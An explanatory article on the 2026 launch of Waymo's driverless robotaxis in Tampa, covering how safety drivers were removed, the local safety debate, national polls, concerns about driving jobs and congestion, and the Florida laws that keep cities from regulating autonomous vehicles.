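# The safety debate over Waymo's driverless cars in Tampa, 2026

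## How Waymo took safety drivers out of its Tampa cars

Waymo is an American company that runs robotaxis, self-driving cars that carry passengers for hire. It began in 2009 as a secret project inside Google, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, still owns it. Riders book through an app, and the car arrives with nobody behind the wheel. In February 2026, the company was providing more than 400,000 trips a week in six metropolitan areas, according to the Associated Press' *Waymo robotaxis coming to Orlando. Tampa is on list for future expansion* (2026). Waymo opened in Tampa, on Florida's Gulf coast, on 1 September 2026, along with Denver and San Diego, bringing its total to 14 cities, according to its *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026).

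The local argument over safety flared up eight weeks before that opening. On 8 July Waymo announced that its Tampa cars would soon run without a safety driver, the trained person who sits behind the wheel and can take over while the software drives. Waymo calls this person an "autonomous specialist". By the next evening, DeVine (2026) had reported a "safety debate" in *Waymo expansion*, for the television station FOX 13. Part of that debate depends on facts that local coverage had left unclear for months, especially whether a person or the software was driving at any given time. A car is driverless only when nobody is behind the wheel, which Waymo calls "fully autonomous" or "rider-only".

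### How the software drives

An automated driving system consists of the sensors, computers and software that together do the driving. Waymo calls its system the Waymo Driver, a confusing name when the question is whether a human was in the seat. In *Driverless cars have touched down in Tampa. Here’s what to know*, Gomez lists its sensors as cameras, radar, audio sensors and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The sensors overlap by design. Cameras pick up colour and shape, so they can read a traffic light. Radar uses radio waves to measure how far away something is and how fast it is moving, and it works better than a camera in darkness and rain. Lidar adds a precise three-dimensional outline of the car's surroundings.

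The software combines these signals into one picture and identifies the objects in it, such as a cyclist or a parked van. It estimates where each moving object will go next, chooses a path and a speed, and sends commands to the steering and brakes. It repeats this many times a second. The software also uses a detailed map of features that seldom change, such as lanes and stop lines, which is why Waymo starts in a new city by mapping it.

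Jeff Farrah, head of a trade association that represents Waymo and Tesla, gave Gomez the standard example of a child chasing a ball into the street and the car stopping. In a real case in January 2026, a driverless Waymo struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a California elementary school. Police reported no injuries, and Waymo said the car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact (Muller, 2026, *Axios Tampa Bay*). The company's computer model estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, answered that a careful driver would have slowed down earlier amid the chaos of school drop-off or taken another street. Both could be right, since Waymo was describing the car's reaction and Koopman the choice of speed beforehand. Fast sensors help a good deal with reacting,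 but less with knowing that a school street at that hour calls for caution.

The Tampa fleet began as electric Jaguar I-PACEs, as Waymo said in November 2025 and Wessling (2025) reported in *Waymo is starting robotaxi testing in three more cities*. It is less certain which car the first public riders got. WIOD's *Waymo Expanding Self-Driving Taxi Program To Tampa* (2025) described a plan to start with the fifth generation of the driving system and bring in the sixth later. On opening day, Waymo's chief marketing officer, Suzanne Philion, said that the launches in San Diego, Tampa and Colorado were bringing the "newest vehicle platform" to more riders. She may have meant the Ojai, an SUV with the sixth-generation system, which Quartz (2026) reported was bound for Denver. But she was describing all three launches together, so her statement doesn't establish which car Tampa riders got.

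### From mapping to public rides

| Date | What happened in Tampa | Behind the wheel | Who could ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2025 | Waymo announced its plans | – | – |
| December 2025 | Cars mapped the streets | A person, driving | No public riders |
| Start date not public | Software drove under supervision | A safety driver | No public riders |
| 8 July 2026 | Waymo announced that driverless operation would begin "soon" | – | – |
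| By 12 August 2026 | Driverless rides under way | Nobody | Alphabet employees |
| 1 September 2026 | Driverless rides opened to the public | Nobody | Invited members of the public |

Lamba (2025), reporting the November announcement for Reuters, wrote that Waymo usually enters a city by mapping it and collecting data, then testing its software under supervision, then giving the public restricted access, and eventually offering fully driverless rides. In Tampa, Waymo changed the end of that sequence by removing the drivers while only employees could ride and admitting the public afterwards. City officials had warned that residents might wait a year, Creative Loafing Tampa Bay reported at the time, but the wait was a little over nine months.

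Local headlines in December 2025 wrongly described Waymo's Tampa cars as driverless. FOX 13 Tampa Bay published *Waymo rolls out driverless cars on Tampa streets* (2025) on 16 December, and the radio station WIOD published *Waymo Begins Driverless Vehicle Testing On Tampa Streets* (2025) a day later. Waymo had said in November that it would begin with human-driven vehicles, and two later accounts support this. The Associated Press wrote that testing and mapping started in late 2025 with "driver-operated vehicles", and Muller wrote of "human-operated cars".

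The two December stories are less dramatic than their headlines, and neither describes a car with an empty driver's seat. FOX 13 described white Jaguars mapping roads, and the city council's chairman, Alan Clendenin, told the station that Waymo was mapping the city ahead of a rollout the next year. WIOD described cars collecting data on traffic patterns, construction zones and weather, and added that some might carry safety staff, depending on the stage of testing. The reporters probably used "driverless" to mean a car that can drive itself, even if a person was driving it at the time. Waymo had made that mistake easy, because its own announcement, *From the road* (2025), quoted Mayor Jane Castor welcoming "fully autonomous vehicles" to the streets just before a fleet with human drivers arrived.

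Mapping reveals little about how safely the software drives, because a person steers while the sensors record the streets. The software first drives in local traffic during supervised testing. The date this testing began in Tampa is not public, but it falls between the first mapping drives and the summer. The best clue comes from a talk that a Waymo representative, John Tufts, gave on 5 May 2026 to the Hillsborough Transportation Planning Organization, the county's transport planning board. According to Citizen Portal's *Waymo tells Hillsborough TPO it is mapping Tampa* (2026), Tufts said that Waymo was still mapping and had a safety specialist in the vehicle. Waymo uses "specialist" for someone who supervises the software, so the software may well have been driving by then. But the account is an AI-written summary with a warning that it may contain errors, and a single word in it is weak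 evidence for a date.

Tufts also said the planned service area, the mapped zone where the company offers rides, would cover roughly 40 to 60 square miles around downtown and include only surface streets. Interstates would need more testing.

Supervised testing is supposed to show whether software that works elsewhere also works in a new city. Axios' *Waymo debuts driverless taxis in Miami* (2025) reported that Waymo compares the software's driving in the new city with a baseline and refines the software accordingly. Waymo (2026) says it also carries out a formal safety review against published acceptance criteria before it deploys the system on public roads. In its Tampa announcements, however, Waymo gave no figure for the miles its software had driven there under supervision, or for how often a safety driver had to step in. People in Tampa could learn what sort of test the company applies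 and that the company considered it passed, but they could not see the local result.

On 8 July, Waymo said in *From the road* (2026) that it would soon begin driving without a human specialist behind the wheel in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver, at first for employees. It also expected to welcome the public "soon" but, as Quartz noted, gave no specific timeline. FOX 13 told viewers in its summary of DeVine's report that their next rideshare could arrive completely empty. This was premature, because nobody outside Alphabet could book a driverless Waymo in Tampa until September.

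Waymo also did not announce when it first ran a Tampa car without a safety driver. Driverless operation had not begun on 8 July, but Alphabet employees were taking driverless rides by 12 August. Gomez's explainer described those rides as already available and dated Tesla's Tampa launch to the previous week. Tesla launched in July, so Waymo's first driverless run was probably in July or the first days of August.

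Employee rides test the whole service, including pick-ups, drop-offs and passenger behaviour, before customers depend on it. They also limit the risk inside the car to Waymo employees, but pedestrians and other drivers in Tampa shared the road with driverless Waymos from the first employee trip, whether or not they had heard of the announcement. For them, the date of that trip, an unpublished day in July or August, is the important one. The change on 1 September was mainly in how many driverless cars they might meet.

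The service was still open only to employees on 19 August, according to Gomez's *Waymo eyes expansion into Pinellas County* (2026). It opened to the public on Tuesday 1 September (Business Observer, *Waymo's driverless taxis now picking up riders in Tampa*, 2026). At first, it was available only to people Waymo invited from a sign-up list of tens of thousands. Waymo dropped the invitations on 14 October, as it announced that day in *From the road* (2026).

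### What leaves with the safety driver

A safety driver's job is to take control if something goes wrong, as ABC News' *Waymo plans to bring its driverless taxis to Washington in 2026* (2025) said of Waymo's tests in that city. The driver has to notice the error and then steer or brake in time. Drivers can miss errors because their attention drifts when a machine does well for hours. But they watch the road independently of the software, so if it mistakes a flooded street for a wet one, the driver may still see the flooding.

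Without a safety driver, the software has to catch its own mistakes. A passenger may notice one, but Waymo doesn't allow riders to sit in the driver's seat or touch the controls. If they try, rider support will come on and ask them to stop, a company spokesman told Muller. Only the automated driving system controls the brakes. Pedestrians at a crossing can also no longer look for a driver's nod, a change that the City of San Antonio's *Driverless Cars Have Come to San Antonio* (2026) raised with residents when Waymo arrived there.

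The cars still get some human help through remote assistance, in which staff elsewhere respond to a car's requests for information or advice when the software cannot determine what to do. For example, if cones block a lane and the software cannot identify which way around them is open, a remote worker can look at the scene and suggest a route. The software then does the driving. This works well enough for a stopped car, because a delay of a few seconds does little harm.

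Advice on request is a poor substitute for a safety driver ready to brake. If a child runs into the road, there is no time to request it. A less obvious problem matters more for the incidents that worry people in Tampa: the software requests advice only when it registers uncertainty. It therefore sends no request when it is wrong with high confidence, which is when a safety driver would be most useful.

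Remote advisers also can't physically move a stalled car. When a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. People had to retrieve Waymo cars in person at least 63 times. Safety drivers would already have been in those cars. In Tampa, that job falls to Waymo's field staff and sometimes to police and firefighters. Waymo had begun training those first responders by 18 February 2026, according to Tampa Bay 28's *Tampa officials get firsthand look at Waymo vehicles ahead of launch*.

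### Tesla's robotaxis on the same streets

Tesla sold driverless rides in Tampa before Waymo did. FOX 13 Tampa Bay's *Waymo driverless robotaxi service launches in Tampa* confirms that Tesla opened its robotaxi service there in July 2026. For the rest of the summer, Teslas were the only driverless cars residents could hail. FOX 13 Tampa Bay's *Tesla Robotaxi launches driverless ride service in Tampa* describes a fleet of Model Y cars in a zone of 25 to 45 square miles around downtown, Ybor City and nearby neighbourhoods. The zone overlaps with Waymo's.

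Unlike Waymo's cars, Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras alone, without lidar or radar, on the theory that if people can drive by sight, a car can too. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, dismissed lidar in 2019 as expensive and unnecessary. Brandon Campbell, who directs Tampa's mobility department, told Gomez that Waymo had presented timelines and planned service areas to officials, but he was not aware of any meetings between local leaders and Tesla.

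A remark about "driverless cars" made in Tampa that July or August may therefore concern Tesla, Waymo or both. Donald Slavik, a lawyer who has sued Tesla over its Autopilot driver-assistance system, asked in Gomez's explainer what such a car would do with a hurricane on the way. Slavik was criticising Tesla's reliance on cameras, so the point about fog and heavy rain applies only partly to Waymo's cars, which also have radar and lidar. The complaint that no human is aboard to make the judgement applies fully to Waymo.

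## What residents, officials and commentators in Tampa said

The headline of DeVine's report of 9 July 2026 included the words "safety debate", but neither it nor FOX 13's one-line summary identifies anyone on either side. The debate predated the report, as people in Tampa had been giving reporters their opinions since November 2025.

Apart from DeVine's report, the opinions on record from before September 2026 come mainly from three news reports and Waymo's first Tampa announcement. These sources give the views of twelve people. Nine spoke in November or December 2025, months before any Waymo drove through Tampa with no one in the front seat. Four spoke in the summer of 2026, none of them as an ordinary resident: the mayor (who had also spoken in November), the head of a city department, an industry advocate and a lawyer.

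### Opinions before the July announcement

On 20 November 2025, the day Waymo announced its plans, the reporter Blake Phillips asked travellers at Tampa International Airport whether they would consider getting into a car without a human driver. Tampa Bay 28's *Waymo bringing self-driving car service to Tampa* quoted five people. Chris Farrell answered "Absolutely not" but thought he might try it in another ten years, once the companies had worked the technology out. Another person, whom the station didn't name, distrusted "the robots". Carol Howard liked the idea of a driverless car that would take her wherever she wanted. Don Frazier, who works in transportation, was worried about his livelihood.

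Only the fifth, Jody Sacone, described living with the cars. She comes from Austin, Texas, where she sees Waymos drive past her home every day. She had no real complaint about them, but said one occasionally gets "hung up" on a busy downtown street when something odd happens that it can't handle. Her account is better evidence than the others' guesses because she had watched this happen.

Tampa Bay 28 introduced these interviews by saying that many residents were sceptical, but five interviews at an airport can't show that. Some travellers at an airport live elsewhere, as Sacone did, and the station chose which answers to broadcast. Phillips also asked about riding in the cars, not about whether they should be on the road, and Farrell could refuse to ride in a Waymo for ten years without minding if one drove past his house.

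Mayor Jane Castor made two predictions about the cars that day, before they had arrived. Waymo (2025) quoted her in its announcement as saying that the technology could give people more ways to travel "while reducing crashes and congestion". She went further with Tampa Bay 28, calling transportation the city's "Achilles heel" and saying, "The more automated vehicles we have, the less congestion we'll have."

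Alongside Castor's statement, Waymo's announcement quoted Irv Slosberg, chairman of Dori Saves Lives, a road-safety group named after his daughter, who died in a traffic crash. Slosberg welcomed Waymo to Florida as a partner in ending traffic deaths and said its technology brought closer a future in which no family would suffer as his had. His loss is a serious reason to want safer cars, but his statement offered no evidence that Waymo's cars are safer. Waymo chose which supporters to quote, so the absence of critics in its announcement is unsurprising.

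Alan Clendenin, the chairman of the city council, told FOX 13 Tampa Bay on 16 December 2025 that he had taken Waymos in Los Angeles during a business trip, including one ride of about 45 minutes, and had found it "very interesting". He said that the state regulates such services, but that Waymo would have to follow the city's rules for operating on its roads. The station counted him among the local leaders who welcomed the company. An uneventful 45-minute ride is a fair test of comfort but almost no evidence of safety, because serious failures are so rare that most passengers will never experience one.

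Tansel Yucelen, a professor of mechanical and aerospace engineering at the University of South Florida, said in the same report that removing the driver means people must shift their trust from a human they can see to a technical system they cannot. A taxi passenger can notice that the driver is tired or looking at a phone, and can ask him to slow down or let her out. A Waymo passenger has no similar way to judge whether the software is interpreting the road ahead correctly, so she has to trust the company that tested it and whoever checks the company's work.

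Yucelen wasn't calling the cars unsafe. He described Waymo's arrival as a "significant milestone for Tampa" and counted the area among the few "test beds" where companies are trying out automated driving on a large scale. An engineer may use that term as a compliment, but it could sound different to residents who never volunteered for a test. After public rides began, he spoke to FOX 13 Tampa Bay again for a report of 3 September 2026 and called the launch important for the whole country.

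### Officials asked questions but did not object

Waymo faced its most direct public questioning before the summer on 5 May 2026, when its representative John Tufts spoke to the county's transport planning board. According to Citizen Portal's AI-written summary, board members pressed him on fares, waiting times and the limits of the service. He said Waymo's prices were competitive with those of other ride-hailing services but gave no detailed figures. He also said the company controls waiting times by managing how it admits new riders. He quoted Waymo's figure of 92% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse, and talked about how the cars could help blind, elderly or neurodivergent people who can't drive.

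These were mostly questions a customer would ask. The summary records that the board intended to keep asking for data, but it records no member opposing the launch. That is weak evidence that nobody objected, because an automated summary could easily have missed a sceptical remark. However, the news reports don't show any Tampa council member or county official objecting either. Muller had thought the Tampa rollout unlikely to meet the political roadblocks that Waymo faced in Boston and Seattle, because the mayor was in favour and state law had long allowed autonomous vehicles.

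Gomez reported that Tampa cannot regulate robotaxi companies, which may help explain why there has been little public comment. Because the service doesn't need the city's permission, the council has very little to vote on, and people have few occasions to object on the record.

Across the bay, St. Petersburg's council voted unanimously to explore regulation after city officials met Waymo's representatives, Connor reported in *Council to explore autonomous vehicle safety standards*. Corey Givens Jr., a council member, saw many benefits in self-driving technology but wanted rules in place if a service came to his city. Tampa's own officials are not known to have asked for as much.

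### Opinions after the July announcement

All four people who commented in the summer did so in Gomez's explainer for the *Tampa Bay Times*, dated 12 August 2026. Tesla's Tampa launch prompted the article, which said the launch had happened the previous week. FOX 13 Tampa Bay had reported the launch on 22 July, so some of the interviews may date from late July. The four were talking about driverless cars in general, or about Tesla's, at least as much as about Waymo's announcement of 8 July.

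Castor was still positive, saying the city was excited to welcome technology that "can make transportation safer, more convenient, and more accessible". This time she didn't mention congestion, her main theme in November.

Brandon Campbell, the city's mobility director, was more guarded. He said he had seen much more outreach from Waymo than from Tesla, and that the city's approach might differ between companies "depending on how willing they are to engage with us". The city's influence depends on the companies' goodwill. Campbell also said the city would monitor reported crashes daily, as it usually does. This is sensible, but it will miss much of what worries people, because a robotaxi that stops in a junction for ten minutes, or drives into standing water and out again, may never appear in a crash report.

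Jeff Farrah, whose association represents both Waymo and Tesla, made two arguments for the cars. One was that software is never drunk or distracted. He is right, and drinking and distraction cause many crashes by human drivers, but the argument leaves out any mistakes that software makes and people don't, like the hesitation Sacone had seen in Austin.

Farrah also argued that the cars keep improving and people do not. He told Gomez that each mile gives a fleet more experience and that what one car learns reaches the others, while human drivers grow complacent and old. He is wrong about new drivers, who get much better in their first few years. His point about fleets is stronger, although "learning" makes the process sound more automatic than it is. Engineers use the recorded miles to revise the software and then send the revision to the cars. They can fix a fault in every car this way, but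 a fault they miss is also in every car, unlike one person's bad driving habit, and a single unusual event can trigger it in hundreds of them at once.

Gomez quoted Donald Slavik, the lawyer who had sued Tesla over Autopilot, as a counterpoint to Farrah. Besides his remarks about storms and Tesla's cameras, Slavik said that "you can't teach a computer everything" in the way that you can teach a human to make judgements, which applies to Waymo as well. But nobody teaches human drivers everything either, and many of them drive into floods. The claim is useful only if it compares the harm caused in situations that the software hasn't mastered with the harm caused in situations that people handle badly.

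Farrah works for the industry, and Slavik has fought one of its companies in court. Reporters choose people like them because they know the subject and will take a clear side. They are good sources of arguments, but their views don't show what people in Tampa generally think.

### Which claims can be tested

The twelve speakers and Tufts made several different claims, and evidence for one often has no bearing on another.

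| Claim | Who made it, and when | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated cars mean fewer crashes | Castor and Slosberg, November 2025; Tufts, May 2026; Farrah, August 2026 | Crashes per mile, compared with human drivers on similar roads |
| The cars cope badly with unusual situations | Sacone, November 2025; Slavik, about Tesla, August 2026 | Counts of stalls and wrong decisions per mile, including those without a crash |
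| Fleets improve and human drivers do not | Farrah, August 2026 | Failure rates of successive software versions on the same streets |
| The cars help people who cannot drive | Tufts, May 2026 | Trips by disabled and older riders, and how long they wait |
| Robotaxis will take driving jobs | Frazier, November 2025 | Drivers' trips and hourly earnings before and after a launch |
| More automated cars mean less congestion | Castor, November 2025 | Travel times and total miles driven, with and without passengers |
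| Passengers must trust a system they cannot see | Yucelen, December 2025 | Surveys can measure the trust, but not whether the system deserves it |
| "I would not get in" | Farrell, November 2025 | Nothing; it is a preference |

The claims in the first two rows are central to the safety debate, and both could be true. A fleet could have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over millions of miles and still occasionally do something in a flooded street or beside a fire engine that hardly any person would do. A supporter therefore can't answer Slavik with an average crash rate, nor can a critic disprove that rate with one alarming video. Each side needs the other to provide a count of how often these strange failures happen and how much harm they do.

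Farrell's refusal is a personal choice, but part of his reason for it can be checked. He wanted to wait until the companies had figured the technology out, and he could use the tests in the first three rows to judge how far they had got. Yucelen's point is harder to settle with numbers, because even a passenger who accepts every published figure still has to sit in the back and watch the steering wheel turn by itself.

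### The concern about driving jobs

Frazier told Tampa Bay 28 that robotaxis "would probably put me out of business if everybody had that". He is the only one of the twelve who mentioned a threat to jobs, but workers in other cities shared his concern. Creative Loafing Tampa Bay reported that Uber and Lyft drivers had protested against Waymo in places such as Seattle. A Boston branch of the Teamsters union had joined a campaign for a city ordinance to regulate autonomous vehicles and study their effects.

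Waymo has carried passengers in Atlanta since June 2025, so drivers' experience there offers some evidence of what happens after a launch. Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026) reported in late August that members of a local drivers' union described lower pay, longer waits between rides and fewer fares since then. Liza Ramsey, speaking for the union, asked the city council for a fee of 50 cents to $1 on each robotaxi ride to pay for job training and grants for drivers who lose work.

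Drivers know what they earn, so their reports deserve to be taken seriously. But the union would likely have heard the same reports if Waymo were not responsible and the drop had come from more people driving for Uber or passengers taking fewer rides in the same months. Trip and earnings records from the ride-hailing companies could separate these causes, ideally by comparing Atlanta with similar cities that had no robotaxis.

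The size of the threat Frazier describes depends on how many passengers switch to robotaxis. *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that robotaxis will have about 8% of the American rideshare market by 2030, which is far from everybody but up from less than 1% in 2025. Robotaxi companies put their cars in particular cities, mostly in the busy parts, so a driver who works in downtown Tampa could lose far more than 8% of his fares while a driver in a distant suburb loses none. If cheaper rides bring in new passengers, the loss would be smaller than the robotaxis' market share suggests.

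People often raise jobs and safety together, though they are separate questions. Rogelberg describes an ordinance that four members of Minneapolis city council proposed in September 2026. It would require every self-driving car to have a licensed driver within reach of the steering and brakes, paid at least the minimum wage. Adam Lane, who handles local policy for Waymo, called it a "de facto ban". He has a point, because paying somebody to sit in each car would remove most of the financial reason for automating it.

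A safety driver who stays alert can catch some mistakes that the software misses, so the safety argument is more than a cover for protecting jobs. Abby O'Brien, a paramedic and union member in Boston, feared that robotaxis blocking an ambulance "could kill people". Her union has an interest in driving jobs, but she may still be right about ambulances. Tampa could not pass an ordinance like Minneapolis' in any case, because the state has kept that power.

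### Would more automated cars mean less congestion?

Castor's claim has the least support of any that Tampa's officials made. She didn't tell Tampa Bay 28 how it would work, but there are some plausible explanations. Crashes block lanes, so if robotaxis crash less, they should cause fewer of the resulting jams. Tufts told the county board that Waymo could carry people to and from public transport, which might persuade some of them to leave their own cars at home. Robotaxis also don't have to circle the block looking for parking after dropping someone off.

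A robotaxi can add traffic because it also has to drive to its passenger. If a woman drives four miles to dinner in her own car, she adds four miles of traffic. If a robotaxi first drives two miles to collect her, the same trip adds six. If she would otherwise have taken an Uber, the total is about the same, because the Uber driver also has to drive to her. If she would otherwise have walked or taken the bus, all six miles are new.

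The effect on traffic depends not just on the number of automated vehicles but on which trips they replace, how far they drive empty, and how many people share each car. A Waymo can seat four passengers, but a person travelling alone still takes up a whole car's worth of road. Traffic would fall if many people sold their cars and then travelled less, or if strangers shared rides. Castor gave no reason to expect either in Tampa. Without one of these changes, cheap and pleasant rides seem more likely to increase traffic than to reduce it.

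Cars that stop in the road add to congestion more directly. Sacone had seen Waymos get stuck downtown, and SFCTA described a far larger case, the mass stall during San Francisco's power cut. More automated vehicles clearly meant more congestion that night. But a blackout is an extreme event and a poor guide to an ordinary day, when avoided crashes could easily reduce congestion by more than a few brief hesitations add to it.

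For now, the Tampa fleet is probably too small to show an effect in either direction. Rogelberg put Waymo's driverless fleet in September 2026 at about 4,000 vehicles across 15 test cities. An even split would give each city fewer than 270, and Waymo's older markets may well have more. A few hundred cars can annoy the drivers stuck behind them, but they can't do much to a whole region's rush hour. Castor was describing a future with many more robotaxis. To test the mayor's prediction, a city would need travel times from before and after such an increase, and it would need to ask the robotaxi companies for their records of the miles their cars drove empty.

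### How the Tampa voices compare with national polls

National polls give a better idea of public opinion than twelve people whom reporters and a company selected. The most useful is a Pew Research Center survey of a nationally representative sample of 5,119 American adults, conducted from 17 to 23 February 2026. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, reported that 71% would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable riding in a driverless car, including 43% who chose "not at all". A further 16% would be somewhat comfortable, and 7% extremely or very comfortable. The survey has no separate figure for Tampa, but few people in any region said they would be comfortable.

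By that measure, Farrell and the unnamed traveller who distrusted robots were closer to majority opinion than the officials were. Most of the twelve speakers were favourable to the cars, or at least relaxed about them, whereas most Americans would rather not ride in one. The difference is largely due to who had a platform. Apart from the mayor, the council chairman, the industry's advocate and the campaigner whom Waymo quoted, almost none of the speakers supported the cars.

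Pew asked people how comfortable they would feel as passengers, which was close to what Phillips had asked at the airport. It didn't ask whether the cars were safer than human drivers, or whether cities should allow them. Rogelberg, reporting the same poll, wrote that 71% would be at least "somewhat uncomfortable", which was not one of the poll's answer options. The headline above her article went further, linking Americans' concern to a proposal to put drivers back in the cars. How comfortable people feel about riding in a Waymo doesn't determine whether they would support such a law, or stricter rules about fire engines.

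Gallup polled Americans from 1 to 16 October, and UPI reported the results on 28 April 2026. The share who saw driverless vehicles as the safest option had fallen to 13%, from 18% in 2018. Over the same period, the share who expected such cars to be common within five years had risen from 19% to 31%.

About 10% of people in Gallup's poll had tried a driverless car, compared with 5% in Pew's. The difference may come from the samples or from what people counted as driverless. Either way, the great majority of those with an opinion had formed it without riding in one.

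In Pew's survey, 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be extremely or very comfortable in one, against 5% of everyone else. The gap doesn't show how much the ride itself changed anyone's mind, because people who are already comfortable with the idea are the most likely to book one. The survey also included only about 250 past riders, or 5% of its 5,119 respondents. Waymo could still reasonably hope that people in Tampa would warm to its cars after trying them, as Clendenin seems to have done in Los Angeles. To find out, a pollster would have to question the same people before and after their first ride, including some who, like Farrell, had no wish to take it.

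## What Florida law leaves Tampa to decide

Tampa's city council can't ban Waymo's cars or set conditions for them. Florida reserves that power through state preemption, meaning a state law bars cities and counties from making their own rules on a subject. The same law defines who counts as the driver when the driver's seat is empty.

### Section 316.85, subsection by subsection

The main rules are in section 316.85 of the Florida Statutes, which legislators last amended in 2019. The Florida Senate publishes the official text as *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing* (2024). The law firm Syfert's copy of the 2025 edition has the same wording on remote operation and local rules.

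Subsections (1) and (2) allow a fully autonomous vehicle to drive without a licensed human operator and with nobody aboard. Florida defines such a vehicle as one with an automated driving system "designed to function without a human operator". Any vehicle with a system designed for that purpose meets the definition, regardless of how well the system performs.

Subsection (3) makes the automated driving system the vehicle's legal operator whenever it is driving, even with a person in the car, unless "the context otherwise requires". During Waymo's supervised tests in Tampa, the software was therefore normally the operator until the safety driver took over. Subsection (3) also stops police and courts from interpreting Florida's other traffic laws as requiring a licensed human, unless one of those laws provides for it.

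Subsection (4) puts robotaxi companies under the state law for ride-hailing companies such as Uber, except for the parts that make sense only for a human driver. For example, they must keep records of rides and have an agent in Florida who can receive legal papers. Robotaxis must also meet the insurance rules in section 627.749. FindLaw's *Autonomous vehicles; insurance requirements* lists at least $1 million of liability coverage for death, injury and property damage, along with injury protection and coverage against uninsured drivers. The car's owner, the robotaxi network or both together can hold the policy.

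Subsection (5) allows a car to run empty while a person elsewhere supervises it or does some or all of the driving. This remote operator must be in the United States and hold an American driving licence, according to the Florida Senate's *2019 Summary of Legislation Passed* (2019). It isn't obvious whether the rule covers Waymo's remote assistance, because someone who suggests a route around traffic cones isn't steering the car but might be supervising it.

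Under the preemption in subsection (6), cities and counties may not tax autonomous vehicles or their operators, charge them fees, set for-hire rules for them or impose any "other requirement" on them. That last phrase leaves a city very little room to regulate, and would seem to rule out local permits, mandatory safety drivers and data-sharing rules. St. Petersburg's council, which voted to explore regulation, faces the same obstacle.

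### What the car itself must be able to do

Section 319.145 requires the car to have a label, where federal law requires one, certifying that it meets federal safety standards or noting any exemption. The car must also be capable of obeying Florida's traffic laws. If the automated driving system fails and can no longer do all the driving, a fully autonomous car must reach a "minimal risk condition". The Florida Senate's *2024 Florida Statutes* (2024) defines this as a reasonably safe state, such as a complete stop with the hazard lights on. Federal vehicle regulations override the section where they conflict.

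This is a weak standard for a city street. A robotaxi that breaks down in a traffic lane and turns on its hazard lights has arguably met Florida's requirement, even if it is blocking a fire engine. The section covers what happens to the failed car but sets no time limit for moving it.

Neither section requires a company to obtain a permit, complete a set number of supervised miles or report a stall that causes no crash. Waymo therefore didn't need to publish its Tampa test results to comply with either.

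### How the 2019 law changed the rules

Florida passed its first law on autonomous vehicles in 2012. The rules were written on the assumption that a human would be in charge of each car, and the Florida Senate's *Autonomous vehicles* (2015) required controls within easy reach of the operator for switching the technology on and off. HB 311, which took effect on 1 July 2019, removed that assumption. The comparison below draws mainly on the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2019), the staff analysis of HB 311's Senate companion.

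| Subject | Before July 2019 | Since July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person who switched the system on, even from elsewhere | The automated driving system |
| Driving licence | The operator needed one | A fully autonomous car needs no licensed operator |
| System failure | The car alerted the operator to take over, and had to be able to stop if nobody did | A fully autonomous car must reach a reasonably safe state by itself |
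| After a crash | The driver had to give details, help the injured and notify police | These duties lapse if the owner promptly reports the crash or the car can alert police |
| Robotaxi networks | No specific rules | Ride-hailing rules and $1 million of liability cover |
| Local rules | Section 316.85 did not bar them | Barred, with exceptions for airports and seaports |

When Governor Ron DeSantis signed the law in June 2019, the Tampa Bay Times reported that the existing rules allowed self-driving cars only with a backup person inside. The staff analysis describes a looser rule, under which the operator needed a licence but did not have to be in the car. Under both accounts, each car needed a responsible human, which Florida has not required since 2019.

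Florida law requires a human driver who injures someone to stop and give reasonable help. An empty car can't give first aid, so the law accepts a call to the police instead. This is realistic, but it leaves the injured person relying on passers-by until an ambulance comes.

HB 311 passed the Senate 37–0 and the House 110–0. DeSantis said he wanted companies that test autonomous vehicles to move to Florida. The staff analysis also included a safety argument, citing a federal estimate that human error or another driver-related factor played a part in 94% of serious crashes. This estimate is weaker support than it looks, because it leaves out the crashes that human drivers avoid.

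### If a robotaxi runs a red light

If a driverless Waymo runs a red light in downtown Tampa and injures another driver, the automated driving system is legally the operator. The system can't pay a fine, and section 316.85 doesn't specify who should be ticketed instead. The Florida Senate's staff wrote in 2019 that responsibility would fall on the system, "potentially including the owner, manufacturer, or seller". A Tampa officer would probably cite the company that owns the car, although the section gives no procedure for doing so.

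Tennessee has been clearer. A new law there lets police mail a citation to a driverless car's registered owner within 20 business days, according to NewsChannel 5's *Police in Nashville can now issue Waymo traffic citations under new law*. Waymo said it was proud to have worked with Nashville on the bill. In Austin, police must submit a sworn affidavit to the municipal court, and they had issued only six such citations, Axios' *Ticketing robot cars comes with extra hurdles* (2026) reports. Ticket counts are a poor measure of safety, because so few tickets could mean that the cars drive well or that officers don't have time for the paperwork.

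The case is simpler if one of Tampa's red-light cameras catches the car, because the camera records its license plate and the notice goes to the registered owner. The camera company checks each possible violation and a police officer then confirms it, according to the City of Tampa's *TPD Traffic Citations*.

The penalty for either kind of ticket is a fine. A person who keeps running red lights can eventually lose their licence, but HB 311 exempted fully autonomous cars from the state's driver-licence rules, so there is no licence to suspend. The fine is also trivial for a company of Waymo's size. If faulty software caused the violation, the more important authority is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls. A robotaxi recall often involves a software update, which can correct the whole fleet.

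The injured driver could claim against the robotaxi's liability insurance. Under Florida's no-fault system, injury protection also pays 80% of reasonable medical expenses and 60% of lost income, regardless of who caused the crash. That coverage can be as low as $10,000, according to the 2019 staff analysis, so the liability policy matters much more after a serious injury.

If the case went to court, Waymo would be the obvious defendant, since it makes the driving system and runs the service. Jaguar might avoid liability. Under section 316.86, in Public.Law's *Exemption from liability for manufacturer when third party converts vehicle*, an original carmaker isn't liable for a defect that another company's conversion caused. The exemption doesn't cover defects that were already in the vehicle.

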